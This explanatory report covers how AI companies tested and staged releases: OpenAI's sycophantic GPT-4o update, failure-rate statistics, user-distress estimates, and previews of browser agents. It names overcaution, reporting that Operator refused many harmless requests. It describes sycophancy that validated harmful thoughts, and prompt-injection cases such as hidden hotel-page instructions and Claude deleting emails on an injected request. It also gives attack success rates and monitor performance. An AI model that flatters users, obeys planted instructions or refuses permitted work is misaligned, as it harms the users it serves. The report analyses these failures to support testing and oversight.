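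The new model then went through four kinds of checks. OpenAI ran it on standard sets of questions about maths, coding and conversation. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff chatted with the model in what they called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving some users the new model and comparing the results with those of users who still had the old one.

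None of the checks before launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

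According to the investigation, engineers had built many candidate versions and put a handful into the A/B test. One known internally as HH was the clear winner, because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. Either way, OpenAI had to decide whether to trust good test results or the unease of a few experts. It launched HH because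 users in the trial had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

### Why the trial favoured a harmful change

OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Flattery can improve all of them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A bigger trial with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

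OpenAI also used thumbs ratings to train the model and then to judge it. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings learns to flatter and then scores well on the same measure. Return visits are a separate measure, but flattery probably increases them too.

The harm can also take longer to appear than the pleasure. Someone who quits a job after ChatGPT praises a hopeless business plan may be delighted with the answer at first. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Mild enjoyment among most users can also outweigh serious harm to a few in an average.

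Evidence from Claude supports this explanation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. They used a language model to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall.

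Ratings were also above average when the transcript suggested that a user had come to believe something false. They were much lower when a user had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice, probably because many of these users expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm mainly when the user notices it. The study could not show how the same people would have rated a franker answer, and users who rate answers may differ from those who don't.

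### Four days in public

OpenAI started rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman wrote on X that it had improved GPT-4o's "intelligence and personality". Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

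The complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, so they don't prove that the trial was wrong about what most people liked. But these users compared answers, which wasn't possible in the trial. A person who receives one compliment may take it as sincere, but the pattern is hard to miss when thousands of people post similar compliments they received for obviously bad ideas.

The rollback was also only partial. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. A developer that hosts its own model can reverse a change within a day, but only by returning to a version it is still willing to offer. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem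 with no easy fix.

OpenAI then promised several changes to its launch process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, could block a launch even when the A/B test was favourable and the evidence against the model was only qualitative.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the standard checks.
- Some updates would have an extra "alpha" phase for users who volunteered to give direct feedback.
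- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The first of these would probably have stopped HH if OpenAI had applied it in April. Its value depends on managers accepting slower growth when their staff have doubts, and the commercial pressure continued. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less flattering, and some users found it cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Whether users returned daily was one of the measures on which HH had won, though the new goal does not show that OpenAI broke its promises.

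### What ten thousand clean tests can rule out

HH's flattery was common, but OpenAI missed it because it did not measure flattery. Other failures are hard to find because they are so rare that even a well-designed test may not contain a single example.

Suppose a developer sends a model *n* test messages and sees no failures. If each message independently has a probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since a higher failure rate would probably have caused at least one failure. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

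A test of 10,000 messages with no failures therefore can't rule out a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. On a service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day, that rate would mean 750,000 failures daily. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need to test 3 million messages without a failure, and there could still be up to 2,500 failures a day.

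The calculation applies to small public previews as well as laboratory tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) warns that a model can give safe answers throughout a small beta test and then reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, the paper gets more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour instead of recording a single pass or fail. A prompt with a 0.1% chance of failure will almost always pass one test, but it has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 attempts.

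The highest probability of failure in a set of prompts tends to rise fairly regularly as the set grows. Next, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is. They extend the line to forecast the risk in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

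That is useful for a developer deciding whether to widen access, but a tenfold error is still large. In tests of forecasts for the single riskiest prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Each line is based on only ten data points, so a few unusual prompts can change the forecast considerably.

### How test messages differ from real ones

Test messages are rarely a fair sample of what people will send, but both the 3/*n* bound and the forecasting method assume that they are. If a tester writes 10,000 messages by varying 50 basic requests, the results are not independent, and the true upper bound is higher than 0.03%. Real conversations can also last for hours and draw on things the user said weeks earlier.

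In August 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's death, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a request seems harmless unless it is read alongside signs of distress in an earlier chat. OpenAI said training on such cases improved safe responses by 50% in its long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not give the starting rate.

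A public preview supplies real messages, but these go out of date as people find new uses for a system. In May 2025, OpenAI said it was seeing much more use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had a year earlier. Even a perfect sample of messages from early 2024 would therefore have contained too few of the conversations in which sycophancy does the most damage.

To test how a model handles rare and serious situations, developers often deliberately choose hard cases. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one of these, far too few to measure how well the model handles them. A set of difficult cases is much more informative, but its failure rate doesn't describe ordinary use.

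In October 2025, OpenAI reported a larger improvement in testing than in real traffic. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an updated GPT-5 gave answers that met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. Unsatisfactory answers therefore fell by about 89% in the test, while OpenAI estimated a fall of 65% in real traffic. Part of the gap may come from how OpenAI built the test. It acknowledged in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that it had chosen cases its existing models were not yet handling well, so the older version was bound to do badly.

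### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also estimated what percentage of weekly users show signs of serious distress. The table converts these estimates into numbers of people, using Hill and Valentino-DeVries's figure of 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number | Share of messages |
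|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row. The figures are based on what people wrote, assessed against OpenAI's own definitions, and are not diagnoses. They also don't show what effect ChatGPT had. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal or psychotic, and a chatbot might make some of them worse, help others, and make no difference to the rest. Measuring the effect would require comparing these users with similar people who did not use ChatGPT.

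The numbers are quite uncertain. OpenAI warned that they could change materially as its methods improved, and that it had to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose 700 of every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that recognised 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The estimated rate would then be more than double the true rate. OpenAI's announcement did not give error rates for its detection or a range around its estimates.

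The estimates could also be too low, since people may hide their distress or express it in ways a detector misses. Mental health professionals told the *Times* that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. This doesn't contradict the 0.07% estimate, which covers only people who show signs of psychosis in a given week, but it suggests that many more people could be vulnerable to a chatbot that keeps agreeing with them.

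Judging the chatbot's responses is difficult too. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations, and they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But the experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

### Harm before OpenAI was measuring it

There are no comparable estimates for the spring of 2025, when HH and GG were in use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. One early warning came in March, when people began emailing Altman and other executives to say that ChatGPT had understood them in conversation as no person ever had.

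Evidence about that period therefore comes mostly from journalists and lawsuits. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases cannot show how common such crises were or what would have happened without the chatbot.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 after he died by suicide that April. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they allege that ChatGPT validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". The *Times* reports that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes any harm at least partly to Adam's misuse of the product. He had started discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before the April update existed,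 so the case concerns more than that update.

In November 2025, four more families filed wrongful death suits, and plaintiffs described ChatGPT as a defective product. By February 2026, a court had coordinated several mental health cases into one proceeding in California, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to file more. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement until the facts came out in court. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the company had removed GPT-4o from the consumer app two weeks earlier. In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

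Unlike usage statistics, lawsuits can provide one person's conversations alongside what happened in their life. But they are a highly selected sample, because families and lawyers bring them when they believe the chatbot caused harm.

OpenAI had some warning of this kind of harm years before public use revealed how widespread it had become. In 2020, the company supplied the model behind Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and OpenAI staff saw users become emotionally dependent on them. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the *Times* that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

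A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also gives good reason to be suspicious of frequent use as a measure of success. In the autumn of 2024, researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people recruited to use it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't establish that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

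### Studying conversations in bulk

A developer's servers hold records of what its users are doing, but there are far too many for people to read, and much of their content is private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's solution. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Clio then discards groups that involve too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts explore the remaining groups on a map or in a hierarchy of topics.

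The Anthropic team tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. It is also cheap, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations. In a sample of one million real Claude conversations, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10%. Smaller groups of people used Claude to interpret their dreams or run tabletop role-playing games.

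Clio also finds misuse that no single conversation would reveal. Anthropic found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless on its own, but Anthropic concluded that the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation. It found other accounts reselling access to Claude. In October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, it used Clio to look for risks its red-teaming had not anticipated. Clio's results also showed that Anthropic's existing filters wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, but often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

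Reports of this kind show what a developer caught and chose to publish. Like OpenAI's 2022 account of GPT-3 misuse, they cannot show the total amount of misuse, because the developer doesn't know how much it missed. Clio is particularly likely to miss isolated events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations and its privacy rules discard small groups. It also covers only what people type, which leaves out their intentions and anything they do afterwards.

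In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues adapted Clio's methods to measure a specific harm. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort a user's sense of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 of this kind.

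The figure is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania, but OpenAI counted users who showed possible symptoms over a week, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the chatbot's behaviour might mislead someone. They also found moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% for software development. Developers who test a model mostly on coding could therefore think it much safer than it is for someone asking whether to leave a partner.

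More than 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one level of a person's on a four-level scale, but it could still have made many mistakes about which cases were severe. The researchers could also study only one conversation at a time, so they could not tell whether a user later regretted following Claude's advice.

### Privacy and outside checks

Better detection usually requires looking more closely at individual users. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link results to accounts. To notice danger across several conversations, OpenAI uses "safety summaries", notes about a user's earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. It keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. These restrictions are sensible, but a person in crisis may still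 not expect a company to keep such notes.

Removing names does not make summaries perfectly private either. Clio offers no mathematical guarantee against someone recovering personal information from its output. Tamkin and colleagues relied on several layers of protection, and when they audited 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in Clio's final output. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways of extracting private information from Clio's summaries.

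Outsiders can check very little of this work. Anthropic and OpenAI decide which figures to publish, and nobody else can repeat the analysis on the same conversations. Sharma and colleagues released their prompts and rating scales, so another company could apply them to its own chatbot. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from sharing usage data even when doing so would serve the public.

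The main alternative is to ask users for their conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their chats collected anonymously. It published one million conversations, with each user's country, state and a scrambled version of their internet address. Anyone can read the messages and challenge another researcher's interpretation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) bases its main analysis on Bing Copilot conversations that Microsoft cannot release, so it repeats the analysis on a larger version of WildChat.

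People who accept free access in return for publication of their conversations are unlikely to be typical, especially when the subject is their marriage or mental health. Tamkin and colleagues found, for example, that WildChat contained many requests for image-generation prompts. Scrambled internet addresses are also a poor way to follow one person over time. The larger collection has huge spikes of apparently non-conversational activity, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* uses only conversations from before September 2024.

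WildChat also becomes outdated quickly. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses 100,000 WildChat conversations to study how chatbots fail, but those conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, so none could include the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

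## Agents that use a browser or computer: previews for small groups

An agent that controls a browser or computer acts for the user, whereas a chatbot's user can decide whether to act on a bad answer. The agent may email the wrong person, make an unwanted purchase or delete a file by mistake, and fixing the model later won't recall an email it has already sent. OpenAI and Anthropic began releasing such agents in late 2024 and early 2025, usually to far fewer people than could use ChatGPT.

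OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives an idea of how often these mistakes happened. Before adding safeguards to Operator, its browser agent, OpenAI tested the model on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

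OpenAI also considered users who ask for something harmful and websites that try to mislead the agent. Developers already had experience with harmful requests to chatbots. Hostile websites were a much bigger problem for agents and were one of the main reasons for starting with small groups.

### Prompt injection

Suppose someone asks an agent to compare three hotels and book the cheapest. One hotel's page includes an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to ignore the other hotels and book this one. The user can't see the instruction, but the agent reads it with the rest of the page and may obey it. Unlike a jailbreak, a prompt injection like this one makes the agent act against its own user's interests.

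Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes a test in which Claude was processing a user's inbox and read an email that seemed to come from the user's employer. The email contained a request to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without checking with the user.

Developers could test only part of this risk before release. OpenAI recruited red-teamers in 20 countries to attack Operator, but advised them to avoid tasks that could cause real harm, so some built mock websites and emails. OpenAI said the red-teamers' findings might not capture the worst risks, and gave this as a reason for starting with a limited group. The Decoder, citing a report by The Information, wrote that concerns about prompt injection had apparently delayed the launch.

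Anthropic had released its first computer-using model three months earlier. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* argued that it was probably better to introduce computer use while models still needed only AI Safety Level 2 safeguards, so that the company could start dealing with safety problems "before the stakes are too high". The Decoder reported that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, criticised Anthropic for releasing the agent without proper safeguards.

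The two companies were partly talking about different risks. Anthropic's argument was about catastrophic misuse of later models, while Zaremba's criticism applied to people using the current one. The early model was too unreliable to do much deliberately. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks on which people generally score 70% to 75%, and during one demonstration it left its task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. But an unreliable agent with access to someone's email can still follow a hidden instruction.

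### How access widened

The table compares four rollouts. Most of the dates for Claude come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), and OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes Operator's launch. Pro and Max are individual subscriptions to Claude, and Max costs more. OpenAI also uses the name Pro, for a ChatGPT plan that cost $200 a month when Operator launched.

| Agent | First users | Early limits | Wider access | Late 2026 |
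|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use | Developers using the API, October 2024 | Anthropic monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media | Pro and Max subscribers, March 2026, as a research preview | Generally available to developers since August |
| Operator, later ChatGPT agent | ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US, January 2025 | Asked before purchases and emails, refused banking transactions, and left passwords to the user | Pro subscribers in more countries, then Plus and Team subscribers in July 2025 | Replaced by ChatGPT Work |
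| Claude for Chrome | 1,000 Max subscribers, August 2025 | Blocked financial, adult and pirated-content sites, and asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data | 10,000 Max subscribers in September, all Max subscribers in November, all paid plans in December | Generally available on paid plans since August |
| Claude Cowork | Max subscribers with Macs, January 2026 | Ran in an isolated virtual machine, with access to the user's files | Pro subscribers four days later, general availability in April | Available on desktop, web and mobile |

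Anthropic released computer use as a public beta rather than starting with a small group. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), it said it was releasing the feature early to get feedback from developers, and advised them to start with low-risk tasks. Developers had to provide the computer that Claude controlled and were responsible for much of the protection. Anthropic recommended that they use a dedicated virtual machine, restrict internet access, limit sensitive data and have a person supervise sensitive tasks (quoted in Willison, 2024).

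Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* announced the general availability of computer use, which Mboizi (2026) reported on 21 August in *Anthropic Expands Claude Computer Use With Browser Access, Skills and File Storage*. The new version could take several actions at a time and had a separate tool for web pages. Anthropic had also added classifiers that scan screenshots for hidden instructions. *Computer use tool*, the documentation for the finished version, still warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images that conflict with the user's. The warning is almost the same as the one in *Computer use (beta)*.

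Operator's preview was narrower and more cautious. On email and other sensitive sites, it paused if the user stopped watching. It also refused many harmless requests, avoiding needless refusals only 55% of the time on a standard ChatGPT test, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. OpenAI later offered Operator to Pro subscribers in countries including Canada, South Korea and the UK, but not yet in the EU, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI Rolls Out Operator, Its Advanced AI Agent, To ChatGPT Pro Users*.

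Operator never reached general availability under its own name. In July 2025, OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT agent and opened the new agent to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers on the first day (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*). Plus subscribers could start 40 tasks a month and Pro subscribers 400. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now says the agent is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work, which the company introduced in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).

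Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic now calls Claude in Chrome, had the most gradual rollout of the four. Anthropic had promised to expand access as it developed stronger safety measures, but within five weeks it had given access to everyone on the Max waiting list. Its release notes for the two September expansions list new features but no new results on attacks. Anthropic published new attack results in November.

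Anthropic also loosened the restrictions. Claude in Chrome can now visit financial sites with the user's permission, and by default a classifier approves routine actions that users previously had to approve themselves. So more people are using the agent, and each checks less of what it does. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still described the extension as "in beta in the Chrome browser" in November 2026, three months after Anthropic announced general availability.

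Anthropic expanded the Cowork preview from Max to Pro subscribers after only four days, which was long enough to find crashes or overloaded servers but not much else. The market was crowded by the time Anthropic added computer use to Cowork and Claude Code in March 2026. Perplexity, Manus and Nvidia had all released desktop agents in the previous weeks, according to *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks* (2026). Anthropic warned that the safeguards on the new preview were not absolute and recommended keeping it away from sensitive data.

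### What the attack tests measured

Developers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the agent to do what the attacker wants. Most web pages contain no attack, so a rate of 11% doesn't mean that 11% of browsing sessions go wrong. Each test below used its own set of attacks, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Attacks used | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
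|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 31 scenarios that had worked on earlier versions | 62% | 23% |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 123 cases covering 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Four types of attack specific to browsers, number of cases not given | 35.7% | 0% |
| Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5, November 2025 | An automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment, roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per result | 8.0% | 1.4% |
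| Claude in Chrome with Opus 5, August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, number of cases not given | 3.8% | 0% |

OpenAI chose the 31 Operator scenarios because older versions had fallen for them, so the rate at which the model fell for them was bound to be high at first. Telling the model to be careful reduced that rate to 47%, and the final model fell for about seven of the scenarios. OpenAI reviewed these cases by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

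A separate monitor, which watched Operator's screen and paused the task if it detected a possible injection, caught that one. In a test on 77 attempts from red-teaming, the monitor missed only one, which had not worked on Operator anyway. It also wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about one in 300. If one screen in 100,000 contained a real attack, the monitor would flag about 10 attacks in a million screens and raise about 3,400 false alarms. With that many false alarms, users may start to ignore the warnings.

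After red-teamers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. The speed of that fix is a good argument for keeping an agent on the developer's servers. Before the update, though, the monitor missed about a fifth of the attacks in the test.

Operator also asked users to confirm important actions. On 607 test tasks in 20 risky categories, it asked in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's own mistakes by about 90%, an estimate that assumes users read what they approve.

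The Claude for Chrome figures come from "autonomous mode", in which Claude asks for fewer confirmations. Safeguards roughly halved the attack success rate, but 123 cases is a small sample. If the cases were independent, a result near 11% would be consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 18%. The uncertainty is greater than that because many of the cases were variations on the same scenario. If Anthropic ran only a few cases of browser-specific attacks, the 0% result is weak evidence that such attacks rarely succeed.

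The November test is better evidence of progress because Anthropic ran the old and new safeguards against the same attacker. With Sonnet 4, the pilot's original safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate from 13.8% to 10.7%, and the new ones reduced it to 2.0%. Anthropic cautioned that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk. An attacker can often try again, and 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

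Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the company's pilot-era test succeeded against its three newest models, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic replaced that test with a harder one, on which the best safeguards from November 2025 reduced the attacks' success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%. The company had cited those safeguards when it opened the extension to every Max subscriber.

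So safeguards that work very well against known attacks may do almost nothing against better ones. The latest attack success rates, 0% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for another model, Fable 5, could likewise rise when attacks improve. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

### What the small groups taught

Anthropic justified the Chrome pilot by saying that internal tests couldn't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice. It planned to use examples from the pilot to train its models and filters. OpenAI similarly expected real use of Operator to reveal new kinds of errors and attacks.

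There is little published evidence that the pilot of Anthropic's Chrome extension uncovered new attacks. When Anthropic expanded the extension in November 2025, it said its accompanying safety post contained "learnings from the pilot". That post credits the extension's improved defenses to reinforcement learning on simulated web pages, better classifiers and expert red-teaming, and does not attribute any specific discovery to pilot users. The August 2026 announcement provides slightly more evidence, listing "real-world monitoring" as one of three sources for the library of attacks used in training. But Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks came from monitoring or whether its red-teamers had already found them.

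OpenAI's evidence is similar. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI says it expanded on the controls from Operator's research preview. That shows OpenAI kept the controls, but not that users had exposed a weakness in them. Both companies may have learned a great deal and kept it private, partly because describing a working attack helps other attackers. They could still publish how many real attacks they detected, how many succeeded and how many were new to them.

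A small preview may also be a poor way to find attacks. Suppose each of the 1,000 pilot users sent Claude to 100 pages a day for a month, and one page in a million contained an injection. Claude would encounter about three attacks. If each had an 11.2% chance of success, there would be a 70% chance that none succeeded. Criminals also have little reason to write hidden instructions for an agent that hardly anyone uses. Willison, a software developer who often writes about prompt injection, was sceptical of Operator's defences for this reason and expected new attacks to work once the rest of the world started exploring it.

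Small groups are much more useful for learning what people want from an agent and which ordinary tasks it gets wrong, because every user provides evidence of both every day. The changes Anthropic announced during the Chrome pilot are consistent with this. It added scheduled tasks, work across several tabs and better navigation on popular sites. In December it added a connection to Claude Code, which it called its most requested feature.

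Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, strongly expected the concept of a browser extension with an agent inside to be "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely, though he credited Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the risks. If he is right, a small preview limits how many people get hurt but only postpones the danger. Anthropic's later results count somewhat against his view, but its safety guide still strongly advises against using the extension for financial accounts, legal documents or medical information.

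### Choosing testers by price

Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* reported that Operator's first users had to pay for ChatGPT's $200-a-month plan, and that OpenAI planned to offer Operator to $20-a-month subscribers later. Anthropic's Chrome pilot required a place from the waiting list and a Max subscription, which cost $100 to $200 a month according to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*.

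A high price is a simple way to keep a group small, and it helps cover the cost of running the agent. A payment record also makes it somewhat harder for a banned user to return under another name. Anthropic called its pilot users "trusted", but paying is a poor test of trustworthiness, since someone planning to misuse an agent can also buy a subscription.

People who pay this much for AI probably know more about it than most. They may notice sooner when an agent does something strange, and they are more likely to forgive it. Anthropic also looked for testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive. This was a responsible precaution, but it excluded many of the people who could be harmed most. A low rate of harm in such a group would be weak evidence that the extension is safe for someone who installs it on a shared family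 computer and approves every request without reading it.

A company that wanted to sell more of its expensive plans would also offer access on those plans before cheaper ones, so the order of access can't show whether safety or sales mattered more. A developer that mainly wanted to learn about the public could invite randomly selected volunteers from every plan, including the free one, and give them access at no extra cost.

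Charging for access also makes a preview a product. OpenAI (2025) called Operator "a product to serve our Computer Using Agent (CUA) model as a research preview". Withdrawing a free demonstration disappoints its users, but withdrawing a paid feature can also lead to refunds and cancelled subscriptions, so the company has a financial reason to keep a paid preview running even if a serious fault appears.

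Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, began as a research preview in early 2025 and became a major source of revenue. By August 2025, Anthropic was selling businesses premium seats that included it, and in January 2026 it extended access to standard seats on its Team plan. Cowork brought the same abilities to office work. Claude Code's revenue gave Anthropic good reason to see a preview as the first stage of a profitable product, whatever else it hoped to learn from one. In October 2026, it gave Pro and Max subscribers a research preview of Claude Duet, an agent meant to act proactively.

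## Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6: vetted users and government review

Anthropic chose the first users of its Chrome extension from people on a waiting list who had an expensive subscription, but for Claude Mythos Preview it selected specific organisations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so in April 2026 Anthropic offered it only to organisations that would use it for defensive security work. By the end of June, the US government also had a say in who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

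The table shows how access changed. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards because Anthropic intended it for general use.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements | Anthropic, after working with the government and others |
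| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A small number of vetted partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic then suspended everyone |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies | The US government |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies | OpenAI, at the government's request |
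| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public again | Anthropic, after the government lifted its controls |

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its programme for defenders Project Glasswing. Quartz (2026) reported the company's claim that Mythos Preview, working on its own, could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes this to the model's general programming skill, since a model that understands complex software well enough to change it can also find its weak points. Mythos Preview had already identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws the software's makers don't yet know about.

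A defender looking for a flaw to fix may send the model almost the same request as an attacker looking for one to exploit. A filter based only on the request can't reliably distinguish the two, which is a strong reason to vet users instead.

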